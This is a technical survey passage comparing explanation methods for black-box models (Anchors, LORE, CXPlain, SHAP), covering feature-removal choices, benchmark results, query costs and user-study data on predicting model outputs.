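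*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. For each image region and each passage of the model's reasoning, it averages each attention head's attention from the passage to the region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads yields 1,152 numbers for each pair. A trained estimator uses these numbers to predict how much the passage would change without the region. The model already computes the attention weights as it writes, so collecting them adds almost no computation. The training examples come only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, so the estimator may be less reliable for wrong answers, which users often have most reason to investigate.

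Asking the language model which words mattered would be simpler. Puli and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 on short film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence followed, either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They told the model to select every word it had based its choice on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. By their definition these explanations encode, because the selected adjective depends on a sentence they leave out.

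Training on measured removals may give better results than a prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes explainer models trained on the results of actual removals to state, among other things, which input tokens were important for a decision. Models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable, and explainers did better the more they resembled the model under study. Even the best explainer can still be wrong about many removals. But the results suggest that for a language model, the choice of explainer matters as well as the choice of training targets, which CXPlain's experiments on small image classifiers could not test.

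## What does it mean to remove or change an input?

Most models need a value for every input, so a program that removes one has to put something else in its place, and the explanation depends on the replacement. Anchors fills the columns outside its rule with values from another row, swaps words for similar ones, and covers image patches with parts of another picture. CXPlain uses zeros or averages. LORE doesn't remove features, but its tree depends on the altered inputs that its genetic search produces. Users see the rule or the map but rarely these replacements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that Anchors' perturbation distribution is closely related to LIME's, so choosing a rule over a saliency map doesn't avoid the problem.

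*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. For example, an older method called occlusion removes features the same way as CXPlain but measures the prediction instead of the error. The three choices are independent, so a programmer could change only the replacement values and keep the rest of CXPlain.

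Random replacements would require more queries, though. With N training examples, p features and k replacements per feature, the program needs N(kp + 1) queries. For 10,000 loan applicants with four features, going from one replacement per feature to 20 would raise the total from 50,000 to 810,000.

### What each replacement asks

In the table below, f is the black box, x_S stands for the features that keep their values, and R stands for the features the method removes.

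| Replacement | What the method computes | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| zero | f(x_S, 0) | What is the output if the other inputs are zero? |
| mean or another fixed value | f(x_S, r) | What is the output if the other inputs have a standard value? |
| values from other rows | average of f(x_S, X_R) over all rows | What is the average output if we fix x_S and take everything else from random people? |
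| values drawn conditionally on the rest | average of f(X) over real cases that share x_S | What output should we expect for a real case if we know only x_S? |
| generated content | f(x_S, x̃_R), with x̃_R from a generative model | What is the output for a plausible input that contains x_S? |

An input's measured effect can depend heavily on what replaces it. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a job, and 90% of applicants have one. For an applicant with a job, setting the job column to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Replacing it with values from other rows lowers the average output only to 0.9, an effect of 0.1. Both figures are correct, but the first compares her with someone who has no job and the second with a typical applicant. Using the column's mean, 0.9, works badly here because no applicant has that value and the lender has no rule for it.

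Some replacements don't fully remove a feature. Covert and colleagues note that blurring an image leaves large objects such as mountains visible. They describe LIME as replacing a value in a table with a different one, so the replacement depends on the value it is supposed to hide. In a yes/no column, the replacement is always the opposite of the original.

### A job and a payslip

The main dispute is between two ways of drawing replacement values from data. Marginal sampling takes them from other rows regardless of the fixed features, while conditional sampling takes them only from rows that match those features. The results differ when features are correlated.

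Suppose half of a lender's past applicants have both a job and a payslip, and the other half have neither. The lender approves anyone with a job and ignores payslips. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) analyses an example with the same structure. To calculate Shapley scores for an applicant with both features, we need the average output when neither feature is fixed, when each is fixed alone, and when both are fixed.

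The average is 1/2 if we fix neither and 1 if we fix the job. The two kinds of sampling give different averages when we fix only the payslip. Marginal sampling takes the job column from a random row, so the average stays at 1/2. The payslip therefore scores 0 and the job scores 1/2. Conditional sampling uses only real applicants with a payslip, who all have jobs, so the average rises to 1. The payslip then adds 1/2 if we fix it first and nothing if we fix it second, so it scores 1/4, the same as the job, although the lender never looks at it. A weaker correlation reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the two columns agree for 90% of applicants, conditional sampling gives the job 0.3 and the payslip 0.2.

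Two other lenders show the opposite problem. One looks only at the payslip, and the other requires both a job and a payslip.

| Lender approves if the applicant has | Marginal score, job | Marginal score, payslip | Conditional score, job | Conditional score, payslip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a job | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a payslip | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three lenders make the same decision for every applicant in the records. Conditional sampling uses only combinations that occur in those records, so it can't distinguish the lenders. Marginal sampling can, but only by including combinations that don't occur there, such as a job with no payslip or a payslip with no job. The difference would affect real decisions if the lenders began to receive applications from self-employed people, who work but have no payslips.

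### Which kind of sampling is right?

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with a causal argument. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Changing the number in the job column doesn't change the number in the payslip column, even if losing a job would stop the payslips in real life. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

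E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Here Y is the program's output, and "do" means that someone sets the inputs instead of observing them. The right-hand side is the marginal average. The argument assumes only that the program's inputs cause its output, so we don't need to know how jobs and payslips are related in the world.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should be defined with the marginal averages, so in their view, estimating the conditional averages more accurately would make the scores worse. The payslip's score of 1/4 is consistent with the proof that irrelevant features score zero, because the proof covers only features that don't change the averages in the Shapley formula, and fixing the payslip changes the conditional average.

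Covert and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that conditional sampling is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If all we know about an applicant is that she has a payslip, we should expect the lender to approve her, because every applicant in the records with a payslip has a job. With conditional sampling, the scores can measure how much information each feature carries.

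*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application, which seems the most reasonable position. Suppose a lender's program ignores race but uses postcodes, which correlate with race. Marginal sampling gives race a score of zero, which is right for checking whether the program uses that column. Conditional sampling can give race a positive score, which is useful for checking whether decisions differ by race. Either score misleads a reader who doesn't know which of these it measures. The choice is still contested, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

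Conditional sampling also requires estimates of averages that are hard to model, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. If only one past applicant earned exactly 31,417, for example, fixing that income leaves only that applicant's row to sample from. Income then seems to determine the decision, even if the lender ignores it. Marginal sampling avoids this difficulty, but it can create visibly artificial inputs, and a model may behave differently on those than on real ones.

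For tables, Anchors samples marginally, so for the lender who looks only at the job, "has a payslip" has a precision of 1/2. Anchors rejects the rule, even though it is always right among real applicants. The formal definition of an anchor doesn't make this difference clear. If 𝒟 is the distribution of real rows, restricting it to rows that satisfy "has a payslip" gives a precision of 1, but the sampling procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues describe gives 1/2.

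LORE needs unrealistic neighbours to distinguish the job column from the payslip column. If every neighbour had either both features or neither, a tree could split on either one and fit the sample perfectly. LORE's mutations can create a person with a job and no payslip. The lender's approval of that person shows that it uses the job.

*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) instead trains its tree on clusters of real data. In the paper's own tests, LUX achieved higher fidelity and more representative counterfactuals than LORE and Anchors. But nobody in this example's real data has a job and no payslip, so the labels alone can't reveal which column matters. LUX also uses SHAP scores to build the tree, and these could identify the column, provided they come from marginal sampling. Calculating the scores and clustering the data take a lot of time and memory for large datasets.

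### Retraining after removal

The values used to replace inputs can themselves greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the inputs in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and most of the fall came from showing the original network a kind of image it had never seen.

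Their test for saliency maps, ROAR (remove and retrain), is based on this result. They rank the pixels of every training and test image by the map's scores and replace the highest-ranked ones with the average colour. They then train five networks from scratch and measure their accuracy, repeating this for shares from 10% to 90% of the pixels. A map that finds the informative pixels should lower accuracy more than a random ranking does. On photographs from ImageNet and on pictures of food and birds, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. Two methods that combine 15 noisy maps did much better, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

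Retraining controls for unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different network from the one that produced the map. If a lender retrains its model without the job column, the new model can use the payslip instead and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, the job would then appear unimportant, although the old model relied on nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

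Hooker and colleagues give an artificial example with 16 features, all of which share a source of noise and only four of which carry information about the label. Replacing the other 12 quickly lowers the accuracy of the original linear model but not that of a retrained one. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly makes these 12 features look important. But the best linear model for these data gives them non-zero weights, because they help it cancel the shared noise. The original model does depend on them, so in this example the test without retraining describes the model better than ROAR, which describes the data.

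Retraining can leak information as well. The position of the masked pixels may reveal the class, much as a selector's choice of features can, and the new network can learn to use it. A map that marks the right pixels might then score badly because accuracy stays high. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is, both in this test and in a variant called ROAD.

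### Photographs that turn into crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined what classifiers predict when parts of an image are missing. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel patches and blacked out some of them before giving the images to a ResNet-50. With half the patches black, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one partly masked flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle. That label makes some sense for the masked picture, but it reveals little about how the network recognises flatworms.

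The network often changed its prediction even when the least important patches were masked first. With a quarter of the image masked, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. CXPlain's main test masked more, 30% of each photograph.

The bias carries over to explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours for the missing patches and compared the most important patches for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the two sets overlapped little more than random selections would. The researchers then masked the highest-ranked patches. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from running LIME on the network itself, on a second copy or on a different kind of network, or was random, so a test like this can't show which explanation is best.

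A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, so a program can drop a patch without replacing it. Jain and colleagues found that when they dropped patches, the transformer's predictions stayed stable or changed to related classes, such as from flatworm to sea slug. LIME's explanations for the transformer also did clearly better than random ones. But dropping patches requires changing how the model runs, which isn't possible for someone who can only query it as a black box.

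Another solution is to train the model on incomplete images. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches missing, the same tests could distinguish good rankings from random ones. FastSHAP's second network also learns from masked images. In both cases, the explanation may describe the new network more accurately than the original.

The bias may be easier to correct than these results suggest. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) adjusts the logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. A linear correction was enough in its experiments, so the paper calls the bias "superficial". That would mean the network still extracts useful information from the visible patches, and the masks mainly distort its final scores. The paper cautions that other kinds of model may be harder to correct. The method also needs the logits,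 so it won't work if the black box returns only a label.

### From pixels and words to concepts

Anchors uses composite photographs instead of black patches, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe these composites as "quite unrealistic". The composites for one picture of a beagle included dogs underwater, in the sky and with human bodies, and the classifier still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that legs and a normal setting matter less to the network than people would expect. This result shows something about what the model computes, even though such pictures are unlikely to occur in use.

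They add that perturbations must be varied enough to reveal the model's behaviour and must change parts that people can interpret. They acknowledge that image patches give some insight but don't let users compare explanations across images.

Generative models can produce more natural replacements, but they may fill a gap with what the program meant to remove. If the program deletes a dog's head, the most plausible replacement is another head, because the body is still there. The prediction then stays the same, and the head seems unimportant. This is another form of the payslip problem, since the rest of the picture carries the same information as the missing part.

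An alternative is to change whole concepts, such as an object in a picture or a topic in a review. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) does this for Anchors, LORE, LIME and SHAP with a framework that the 2026 version calls UnCLE. One model first lists the concepts in the input. The program then picks at random which concepts to keep, and a generative model writes a new text or edits the image to match. The new version must not contain the other concepts, which prevents the generator from putting them back. The black box classifies each version, and the original algorithm looks for a rule about the concepts.

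The candidate conditions in Anchors become "contains this topic" or "contains this object", and the search doesn't change. LORE fits its tree to yes/no columns that record which concepts are present. For a photograph of a pickup truck, Anchors could then return a rule about objects instead of irregular patches, and LORE could identify objects whose removal would change the prediction.

Liu and colleagues tested this on several models, including DeepSeek-V3 as a text classifier and Qwen2.5-VL, which answered yes/no questions about images. They measured coverage and precision on inputs with altered words or image patches, so that they could compare the two versions of each method on the same inputs.

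| Model and task | Method | Coverage, words or patches (%) | Coverage, concepts (%) | Precision, words or patches (%) | Precision, concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions about images | Anchors | 10.5 | 21.8 | 75.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions about images | LORE | 8.5 | 21.8 | 64.7 | 73.2 |

On film reviews, concepts raised the coverage of Anchors for DeepSeek-V3 from 4.7% to 23.5%, and on fake news from 3.4% to 22.8%. The higher coverage is plausible because a rule about a topic can apply to many wordings. Across all models, average precision rose by 13.0 percentage points for Anchors and 10.6 for LORE, but LORE's rules for Qwen2.5-VL were still wrong for about a quarter of the inputs they covered.

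The rules now depend on the generator as well as the black box. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, 96.8% of the altered inputs contained the requested concepts. Results were similar for a second image generator and a large Qwen model, while a smaller Qwen model was right in 91% to 92% of cases. But this check doesn't show whether the rest of the input stayed the same. If the generator removes a complaint about the acting and also makes the review sound more cheerful, the black box's output may change because of the tone, while the rule mentions only the acting.

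DeepSeek-V3 wrote the altered reviews and then classified them, and it may classify its own sentences more easily than those of real reviewers. The tests with other generators measured only whether the requested concepts were present, so they don't show whether another generator would lead to the same rules.

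## How do the three compare on stability, coverage and cost?

The most direct comparison of Anchors and LORE comes from LORE's own developers. In the LORE paper, Guidotti and colleagues applied both methods to the adult, compas and german datasets. The rules had similar average precision, which is to LORE's credit because Anchors searches for rules with at least 95% precision and LORE has no such threshold. LORE's rules also had higher coverage on all three datasets.

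Anchors maximises coverage, which its paper defines as the share of perturbed inputs that satisfy a rule, while Guidotti and colleagues' comparison with LORE used the share of test instances that satisfy it. For tables the two may be close, because Anchors builds its perturbed rows from real ones. A bigger problem is that the comparison measured coverage on test instances but precision on artificial neighbours of the instance being explained. A rule can be precise among those neighbours and also cover many distant test rows where nobody checked its precision.

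For example, if LORE's sample is too narrow, it can return the rule "has a job, so approve" for the lender who requires a job and either savings or no debt. The rule has a precision of 1 on that sample, and among applicants generated by coin toss it covers twice as many as "has a job and has savings". It looks better by these two measures, but the lender refuses a quarter of the applicants it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with simulated users by measuring precision and coverage on the same test rows.

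Guidotti and colleagues also ran each method ten times on the same instance and compared the features in the ten rules. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The results for two of their three kinds of model were:

| Data and model | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| german, neural network | 0.69 | 0.53 |
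| german, support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| compas, neural network | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| compas, support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| adult, neural network | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| adult, support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.67 |

LORE scores higher in every comparison, by between 0.01 and 0.50. The smallest margin is negligible given standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.20. The score of 0.32 is about what would result if each pair of runs returned two-feature rules with only one feature in common (1/3).

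The coefficient ignores thresholds, so "income above 900" and "income above 2,000" count as the same. This probably helps LORE, whose trees set new thresholds in every run, while Anchors picks from ranges fixed in advance. Long rules also have an advantage, because replacing one of four features still gives 3/5. But length probably doesn't explain the gap on german, because LORE's rules averaged 2.2 conditions in one test on that dataset and anchors averaged the same in the audit by Ignatiev and colleagues, although the models differed.

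### Other benchmarks

Most other comparisons come from people with a method of their own to promote. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, tested Anchors and LORE on adult and german, but several of them had also developed LORE. They measured fidelity on 50 test records and instability on 30. Instability at an instance x is

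L = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the explanation written as a vector of numbers and x′ ranges over similar instances. A high value means that the explanation changes a lot when the input changes only a little.

| Data and model | Fidelity, Anchors | Fidelity, LORE | Instability, Anchors | Instability, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.982 | 27 | 30 |
| adult, CatBoost | 0.988 | 0.989 | 7 | 28 |
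| german, logistic regression | 0.730 | 0.983 | 101 | 622 |
| german, XGBoost | 0.802 | 0.982 | 121 | 726 |
| german, CatBoost | 0.620 | 0.981 | 124 | 757 |

On the german dataset, LORE was about six times as unstable as Anchors, although in the LORE paper it was the more stable of the two on the same data. Both results can be right, because one compares repeated runs on a single applicant and the other compares different applicants. But the ratio is close to six for all three models, which may have more to do with how the benchmark turned rules into numbers than with the methods. Bodria and colleagues conclude that no method they tested, including LIME and SHAP, was remarkably stable.

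A 2025 comparison covers more datasets. *Explanations Go Linear* scored the rules of Anchors and LORE for boosted trees on six tables:

| Dataset | Robustness, Anchors | Robustness, LORE | Faithfulness, Anchors | Faithfulness, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aids | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| austr | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| bank | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| breast | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
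| churn | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| compas | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Higher is better in every column. Neither method is better overall, and both have very low robustness, while the most robust method in the comparison scored between 0.45 and 0.96. A single surrogate tree for the whole dataset has an advantage in robustness because similar rows usually end up in the same leaf and get the same rule. LORE instead fits a new tree for each instance, and Anchors runs a new search for each one.

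For Anchors, much of the instability seems to come from that search. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) took 100 test rows from each of three datasets and made 50 copies of every row, with noise too small to change the prediction. Anchors returned an average of 10 different rules per row on compas, 7 on nhanesi and 14 on attrition. The paper's own method returned between 1.1 and 1.5. Without any noise, Anchors still gave about 7 different rules per row on compas, so most of the variation there was already present between runs on identical inputs. (The standard deviations in the paper, such as 139 for an average of 7, are impossible for counts out of 50 and are probably variances.)

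Producing several rules for one applicant isn't necessarily a defect, because more than one rule can be correct. The lender's applicant with all four features has two correct anchors, so a program that alternates between them is correct each time. But an applicant who asks twice and gets different answers has reason to doubt both, and a lender that must record its reasons would need to fix the random seed.

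Anchors for different instances can also contradict each other, which Ribeiro and colleagues thought unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) tested this by repeating their experiments on the census, re-arrest and loan data with four kinds of model. It generated anchors for every row of the validation set and looked for overlapping rules with different predictions. It found conflicts in all twelve combinations of data and model. Random forests often had the lowest share of conflicts and logistic regression the highest. This experiment doesn't compare Anchors with a competing method, so it is closer to an independent test than the others.

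Anchors can conflict even when each has high precision, because precision limits how many inputs two conflicting rules can share but doesn't prevent them from sharing a few. A validation set with 1,000 rows can yield 1,000 anchors, which form almost 500,000 pairs, and it would be surprising if none of them conflicted. Someone who collects anchors into a rulebook for the whole model has to account for these conflicts, but someone who reads a single anchor can ignore them.

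*CFIRE* (2025) makes such rulebooks by combining many local explanations into one set of rules. It reports that these sets agree with the black box better than sets built from ordinary Anchors in most cases. Agreement was similar for an idealised version of Anchors, but its rule sets were almost always larger, often much larger. For each task, *CFIRE* also counts how many of 50 trained models a method can produce a usable set for, meaning one with above-chance precision and at least one rule for each class. This measure is useful beyond this comparison because an average precision hides the cases in which a method produces no rules for one of the classes.

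*ReasonX* compares its own rules with anchors on 100 test instances per dataset. Raising the precision required of Anchors made the anchors longer and reduced their coverage, but they were still shorter on average than ReasonX's rules. Anchors returned a rule for every instance, whereas ReasonX returns none if its surrogate tree isn't confident enough. Averaging over only the instances that received a rule can therefore make a method that skips difficult instances look better than it is.

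### Measures that favour one kind of explanation

No single measure in these studies applies to Anchors, LORE and CXPlain alike. Precision and coverage can be measured for rules, but not for a CXPlain map, which doesn't specify where it applies. A tester can mask the features a map ranks highest and see how far the output falls, but can't do the same with an anchor, because its conditions aren't ranked. Liu and colleagues used coverage and precision for Anchors and LORE, and a deletion test for LIME and SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats Anchors as a boundary case in its table of formal properties for the same reason. Jethani and colleagues compared CXPlain with FastSHAP by masking and restoring image regions, which doesn't show how either would compare with a rule.

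The fidelity test favours LORE because it uses the same sample that LORE's tree was fitted to. An anchor makes no prediction for inputs outside its rule, so whoever runs a benchmark has to choose how to treat them. The low fidelity of Anchors on the german dataset may be due as much to that choice as to any fault in the rules.

Scores tend to do better than rules on the instability measure, because a rule either includes a feature or doesn't. Suppose the applicant with a job, savings and no debt takes on debt, which changes the input by a distance of 1. Her Shapley scores for job, savings and freedom from debt go from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so L is about 0.41. A rule can be written as a list of ones and zeros for the same three features. If her first anchor was "has a job and has savings", it stays valid and L is 0. If it was "has a job and has no debt", it has to change to the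 other rule, and L is √2, or about 1.41. Because the measure takes the worst case among the neighbours, one such change can determine the result.

An unchanged explanation would have been wrong in the second case, because "has no debt" is no longer true of her. Explanations should therefore be stable between runs on the same input, where neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Between different applicants, L can also be low because the method misses real differences in how the model treats them.

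### How many queries each method needs

The totals in this part are calculated from the papers' published settings and don't appear in the papers themselves. LORE evaluates two populations of 500 candidates once at the beginning and again after each of ten generations, which makes 2 × 500 × 11 = 11,000 queries per instance.

This is an upper limit on the number of queries, because a program that stores earlier answers can reuse them. The 500 starting candidates are identical copies of the instance, so they need only one query. Candidates that crossover and mutation leave unchanged need no new query. With a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.2, about 60% of the candidates change in each generation, so such a program would need roughly 6,000 queries.

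For a table with 40,000 rows and 12 features, CXPlain makes 40,000 × 13 = 520,000 queries before training starts. Counting only queries, CXPlain's total matches LORE's after about 47 explanations, or about 87 if LORE stores its answers.

*CXPlain* states that the one-off computation is typically offset quickly, but a lender that needs 20 explanations a month and changes its model every two months would get only 40 from each explainer, short of the 47 needed to break even. The comparison also leaves out the time to train the explainer and the need for rows with known correct answers. The break-even point depends on the alternative too, and rises to 40,000 explanations when CXPlain is compared with masking each applicant's features directly.

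The time these queries take depends on the speed of the black box. At a thousandth of a second per query, one LORE explanation takes 11 seconds of querying and the preparation for CXPlain takes under nine minutes. At a tenth of a second per query, without running queries in parallel, the LORE explanation takes 18 minutes and the CXPlain preparation more than 14 hours.

Anchors has no fixed number of queries, because it stops sampling a rule once the confidence bounds are tight enough to judge it. The total can be estimated roughly from the number of candidate rules. For 12 features and a rule with three conditions, a greedy search considers 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 candidates, and a beam search of width ten considers up to 12 + 65 + 100 = 177. If each candidate took 100 queries on average, the greedy search would use 3,300 queries and the beam search up to 17,700, compared with 11,000 for LORE.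 That average is an assumption, and a rule just above the precision threshold can take thousands of queries.

Few outsiders can send thousands of queries to a bank's system. Guidotti and colleagues assume that LORE can send unlimited queries, which they consider realistic in a court case or when a company tests its own product. The assumption is just as important for Anchors and even more important for CXPlain, because someone challenging a single decision probably wouldn't get permission for half a million queries and wouldn't have 40,000 past applications to send.

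### Measured times

In the benchmark by Bodria and colleagues, Anchors was faster than LORE on adult and at least as fast on german. The times are rounded to the order of magnitude:

| Data and model | Anchors (seconds) | LORE (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic regression | 2 | 15 |
| adult, XGBoost | 5 | 50 |
| german, logistic regression | 2 | 2 |
| german, XGBoost | 2 | 4 |
| german, CatBoost | 2 | 6 |

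LORE generated 1,000 neighbours in each case. The paper mentions a minimum precision of 0.40, apparently for Anchors as well as for another rule method. If so, Anchors' task was much easier than at the usual 0.95, and its times would make it look faster than it usually is. The later version LORE_sa, which generates five neighbourhoods, is slower still, averaging 316 seconds per explanation in its developers' tests.

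ReasonX was one to two orders of magnitude faster than Anchors. It reads its rules from an existing tree, while Anchors has to query the black box throughout its search. Like CXPlain, ReasonX is fast because it does most of its computation before anyone asks for an explanation.

The time Anchors takes to find a rule grows faster than the number of features. Yu and colleagues estimate that the average time grows in proportion to k·n·log(n)·log(n/τ)·T, where k is the number of conditions in the rule, n is the number of features in the input, and T is the time for one query. By this formula, going from 50 image patches to 100 makes the search take about 2.8 times as long for a rule of the same length.

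Their program MAnchors, which starts from stored half-finished rules, saves the most where queries are slowest. It was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the ordinary search for the tables, the images and a random forest that classified text, and it needed between 32% and 54% fewer samples. For Llama 3 it was 8.7 times as fast, with 87% fewer samples. A second language model, Gemma-2-2B, gave smaller gains:

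| Task for Gemma-2-2B | Anchors (seconds) | MAnchors (seconds) | Fewer samples | Coverage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment (SST-2) | 270 | 59 | 78% | 0.17, 0.13 |
| news topics (AG News) | 259 | 89 | 66% | 0.50, 0.48 |

Coverage on the sentiment task fell by almost a quarter, though Yu and colleagues describe the changes as modest. The savings also depend on having explained similar inputs before. In these tests the program needed up to 100 inputs per category to build a useful store, so it does little for someone with one prediction to explain. Even a minute per sentence is too slow for a program that has to respond while a user waits.

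Accepting less reliable rules also saves time. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) does this to find the words that most often serve as anchors across a collection of texts. It uses a language model to generate 50 replacements for each masked word instead of 500, which reduced computation without harming the results and sometimes improved them. It also lowers the required precision from 0.95 to as little as 0.55 for words that have often been anchors before. Errors in single anchors matter less in a count over thousands of texts, but a person given one of these anchors to explain a decision could get a rule that fails almost half the time.

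### Matching the method to the task

Someone contesting a decision needs to know what would have changed it, and LORE is the only one of the three designed to show this. The change it suggests still needs to be checked against the black box, and it must be possible in real life. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* describes "phantom branches", parts of LORE's tree that come only from generated neighbours and match no row in the real data. These branches can help show which columns the model uses, but they are useless as advice.

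Anchors is more useful to an engineer investigating one wrong prediction. Its rule shows which features were enough to produce the mistake, and the engineer can check whether the model also fails on other rows that satisfy the rule. CXPlain suits a lender that wants to screen every decision, for example by flagging those where the postcode gets a large share of the score. A low share doesn't mean a decision is fine, because the postcode's score can be zero when another column carries the same information.

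| | Anchors | LORE | CXPlain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | one rule, with its precision and coverage | one rule and a set of counterfactual rules | a score for every feature, with optional intervals |
| Data types | tables, text, images | tables; text and images with LORE_sa | tables, text, images |
| Needs besides the black box | sample data or another source of replacements | ranges and typical values of the features | many examples with labels |
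| Guarantee | precision of at least τ with probability 1 − δ, under the perturbation distribution only | none about the black box; the rule has no exceptions in the tree | none; the intervals don't detect errors that all the explainers share |
| Main failures | exceptions that the perturbations rarely produce; different rules in different runs; very long rules near a boundary | counterfactuals that the black box rejects or that no real person could follow | zero scores for features that can replace each other; unreliable scores for unusual inputs |
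| Queries | no fixed number; often thousands per instance | up to about 11,000 per instance | N(p + 1) once for N examples with p features, then none |
| Suitable task | checking one failure | contesting a decision | screening many predictions |

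## Do rules help people predict what a model will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. A model that people can predict is called simulatable, and a good explanation should make it more so. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measures this with two tests, both adapted from a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people study some explained predictions and then predict the output for other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

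Suppose a loan officer has read the anchor "has a job and has savings, so approve" for the lender who requires a job and either savings or no debt. She correctly predicts approval for an applicant with a job, savings and a debt. But the anchor doesn't apply to an applicant with a job and no savings. Some studies let participants answer "I don't know" in such cases and others make them guess, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

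### Students with one or two explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two of the tasks used the census table (adult) and the re-arrest table (rcdv). The students looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new rows. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Students who saw anchors for one table saw LIME for the other.

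The remaining two tasks used a system that answers questions about a photograph, with one photograph per task. The students predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations, choosing from five possible answers. LIME explanations had at most five terms, and anchors had one to five conditions.

Participants were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know", so precision is the share of attempted predictions that were right. The last two columns below come from multiplying the published averages, so they are approximate.

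| Task | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Questions attempted (%) | Seconds per prediction | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 44 | 36 |
| adult | one LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 | 61 | 28 |
| adult | one anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 | 43 | 0 |
| adult | two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 | 71 | 8 |
| adult | two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 | 54 | 8 |
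| rcdv | none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 | 53 | 11 |
| rcdv | one LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 54 | 1 |
| rcdv | one anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 24 | 1 |
| rcdv | two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 | 46 | 17 |
| rcdv | two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 | 43 | 2 |
| photograph 1 | none | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 24 | 15 |
| photograph 1 | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 | 41 | 30 |
| photograph 1 | anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 | 30 | 2 |
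| photograph 2 | none | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 21 | 10 |
| photograph 2 | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 | 41 | 13 |
| photograph 2 | anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 | 27 | 0 |

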